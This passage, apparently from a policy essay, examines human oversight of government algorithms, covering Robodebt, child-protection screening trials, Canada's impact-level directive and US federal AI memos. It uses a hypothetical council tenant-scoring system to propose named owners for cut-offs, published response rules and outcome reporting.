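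The Polish advisers fail several items on the list at once, which is a reason to use the list as a set of questions for one agency rather than as twelve separate findings. The paper's account of Robodebt is less convincing. According to the paper, staff could in theory override the system, but management targets kept them from doing so. The department's manual, however, gave Deanna Amato's compliance officer no power to override it.

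EDPS draws on Green's article, so its agreement with him is not independent confirmation. It is more hopeful than he is about what better working conditions and design can achieve. Its recommendations include enough time for each review, training on past failures, and a second reviewer for critical decisions. It also describes how airport security systems insert fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tell screeners at once whether they spotted them. Northfield could do the same with a few invented files, each containing an obvious mistake. An officer who approved one would find out within minutes, and no tenant would be harmed.

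Another of its suggestions, asking officials for their own view before they see the output, can leave the tool with little effect on decisions. Teams in Douglas County worked in that order, and high scores changed only two decisions. An agency worried mainly about officials deferring to a bad tool might accept that, but it should then ask whether the tool is worth paying for.

### How far the field trials answer Green

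Green wrote before most of the child-protection trials came out, and the best of them contradicts part of his case. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, children appeared to fare better when teams could see a score, and simulated decisions by the algorithm alone did no better. Green also advises agencies to change or abandon a tool that ignores information essential to the decision. But the county deliberately left the new allegation out of its model, and staff considered it themselves.

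This evidence comes from one county, and results elsewhere were weaker. The trial also compared decisions made with and without a working tool, so it did not test whether staff would notice a badly faulty one. Allegheny's faulty scores came closer to testing this, and Green acknowledges that staff there caught many of the errors. His claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is therefore too broad, but an agency that expects its staff to oversee an algorithm still needs evidence of how well those particular staff do it.

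None of these trials shows who takes the blame. A screening team could make excellent decisions for years while the director who approved the cut-off never had to explain it. Green argues that effective oversight would make matters worse in one respect, because critics would find it harder to oppose a tool that violates people's rights no matter how accurate it is. Whether that is a drawback depends on what the critics object to. Officers who catch errors answer part of the complaint that Northfield's model flags the wrong tenants, but they don't answer the complaint that a landlord should not be scoring tenants' private lives at all.

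Green's argument about false reassurance rests on examples such as Detroit and Austria. He does not compare governments that require human review with those that do not, so he cannot show that the requirement led any government to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. The examples do show that leaders use the human reviewer as a defence, which is enough reason not to accept that defence automatically.

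### Justification first, then a vote

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing and then win public approval before using it. He does not want algorithms to decide alone.

The agency's written justification first addresses whether the use is prohibited. Green would ban police facial recognition, for example, however accurate it is. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what people stand to lose.

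| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Humans mainly decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mainly decides | Humans mainly decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If humans and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and monitoring after launch.

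The agency then publishes its report and seeks approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments report to the elected council, which discusses each proposal in public and votes on it. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains its response. Courts often check whether the agency really responded to the comments.

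Northfield would have struggled to write an honest report. Its officer noticed Maria's new payday but was too busy to act on it. A test with a realistic workload would have exposed this problem before any tenant received an invitation.

The contrast between Green and Chen's volunteers and the Colorado social workers suggests that laboratory tests may mislead. A small randomised trial in the agency itself would be better evidence, with a set date on which the agency must end the trial or justify continuing it. Green's default also favours whatever the agency did before. Nobody had to publish a report defending how Allegheny's staff chose referrals before they had a tool. Green notes that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the status quo, but his procedure puts the burden of proof only on the algorithm.

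Approval can become a formality, just as a signature can. Councillors may receive a long technical report at the end of a crowded agenda, from the only people who understand the system. Cabinet approved Robodebt on a proposal that did not mention income averaging. A department could also answer every later complaint by saying that the council had agreed, using the vote instead of the official to deflect blame.

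An approving body is harder to mislead if it hears from an independent tester and from people the system will affect. The approval should also lapse when someone changes the cut-off or the response. Otherwise Northfield's manager could raise the cut-off to 40% the week after the body approved 30%.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government has gone further than most in naming a senior person who is responsible for a system. Under Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, that person is the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, unless the head of the department names someone else. The department completes a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result, which places the system at one of four levels. The 2023 version of the directive set these rules:

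| Level | Likely impact | Who may take the decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system alone | Nobody in particular |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system alone | Nobody in particular |
| III | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | A human takes the final decision | The head of the department |
| IV | Very high; irreversible | A human takes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

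Under these rules, Northfield could probably automate Maria's interview invitation, but a person would have to decide whether to end her tenancy, and the council's chief executive would have to approve the system beforehand. The approval matters more for accountability than the human decision, because it identifies who chose to use the system. Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system from the directive. Departments must keep the right to test a supplier's software and to let outsiders audit it, rights that would have helped the teachers in Houston.

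The directive has gaps. The official who wants the system is also responsible for the questionnaire that determines how much scrutiny it gets. Experts must review systems above the lowest level, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that since 2023 departments have had to publish the findings before launch. But the 2023 rules do not require anyone to test whether officials can oversee the system, a step that Green found missing from existing policies. The directive also does not bind the provinces, which run most welfare and child-protection services.

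There is little evidence of compliance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister sign a compliance report for each system before launch, and that the secretariat publish an annual summary. The stated goal was to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that the secretariat had no routine way of checking it. The proposals would also have required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and to use them to correct the system. They listed unacceptable uses, including police action against someone based only on a predicted probability of crime.

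Amendments followed in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes them as strengthening senior-level accountability, testing and monitoring. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting American AI risk guidance to Canada.

The government compiled its public register of AI systems partly from access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, so outsiders had to ask before some of this information was collected in one place. That does not prove that departments broke the directive, because the register covers AI more widely than the directive does.

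### American federal agencies

The United States has relied on instructions from the White House budget office. A March 2024 memo, M-24-10, required federal agencies to publish plans for complying with its rules on AI. Tobin-Miyaji (2024), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, found in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* that only about half of the agencies had done so by the September deadline, and that the published plans disclosed too little about the systems in use and their potential effects on people's rights and safety. Publishing a plan was among the memo's easiest requirements, though a missing plan does not prove that an agency misused AI.

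In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced that memo with M-25-21. Its main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, train staff, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer human review and an appeal. They had a year to comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement with a written explanation. The words "principal basis" leave more room for argument than Canada's rule does, because an agency can say that a score was only one of several factors.

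In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) credits Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana with building stronger frameworks through measures such as inventories, impact assessments and human review, but warns that review can still decay into "procedural theater". In his research, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate, and those who had come to rely on a system were then worse at spotting even obvious errors. If officials behave the same way, a test at launch will overstate how well they oversee a tool two years later, so the agency would have to repeat the test.

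### Making the policymaker answerable

None of these rules reliably reaches Northfield's committee. A few fairly cheap measures would.

The council could publish its response rule in full, including the 30% cut-off, the ten-day default, the reason for each and the number of households affected. Fraud investigators reasonably object that a claimant who knows the exact cut-off may stay just below it. They could show the cut-off to an independent auditor and publish the rest, including what happens to people after they are flagged and how often flags are wrong.

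Each cut-off also needs a named owner, who signs a statement of the reason for it and the date it will be reviewed. Canada's directive names an owner for the whole system, but a system can contain several cut-offs, and people may change them separately. The owner must have the power to change the cut-off and to ask for more staff. If Northfield named the housing manager, the manager would become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a cut-off raised only because an interviewer had left. The chair of the housing committee would be a better choice, because the committee can choose between raising the cut-off and paying for more staff.

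Records of overrides can reveal faults in the rule as well as in the staff. Suppose officers override 45 of 150 interview recommendations in a year, and in 30 of those cases they write that payday falls just after rent day. The committee should then let tenants choose their payment date, instead of relying on busy officers to spot the problem in each file. Managers may misuse the records by treating a high override rate as misconduct, as some staff in Poland feared their superiors would. The council should therefore report the rate as a measure of the rule and also ask officers for a short reason when they accept a recommendation, at least in a random sample of cases.

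Scores need limits on reuse, because an owner cannot answer for a use that nobody told them about. Northfield's grants staff and Chicago's police both used lists for purposes they were not built for. Canada requires departments to update the impact assessment when a system's scope changes. A stricter rule would require the owner's approval before any new use, and would require scores to be deleted once they no longer serve their original purpose, except for a protected copy for auditors.

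The evaluation has to cover what happened to people after the response. Canada's directive requires departments to publish information on how well a system meets the programme's objectives, which is already better than reporting the model's accuracy. Northfield's objective is presumably to keep tenants housed and the rent paid. Its report would give the number of interviews, repayment plans, broken plans and evictions, with the same figures for similar tenants it did not interview. Each year the chair would present the report to the full council, where opposition members could ask why a missed instalment on a plan meant to help Maria had led to a notice to leave.
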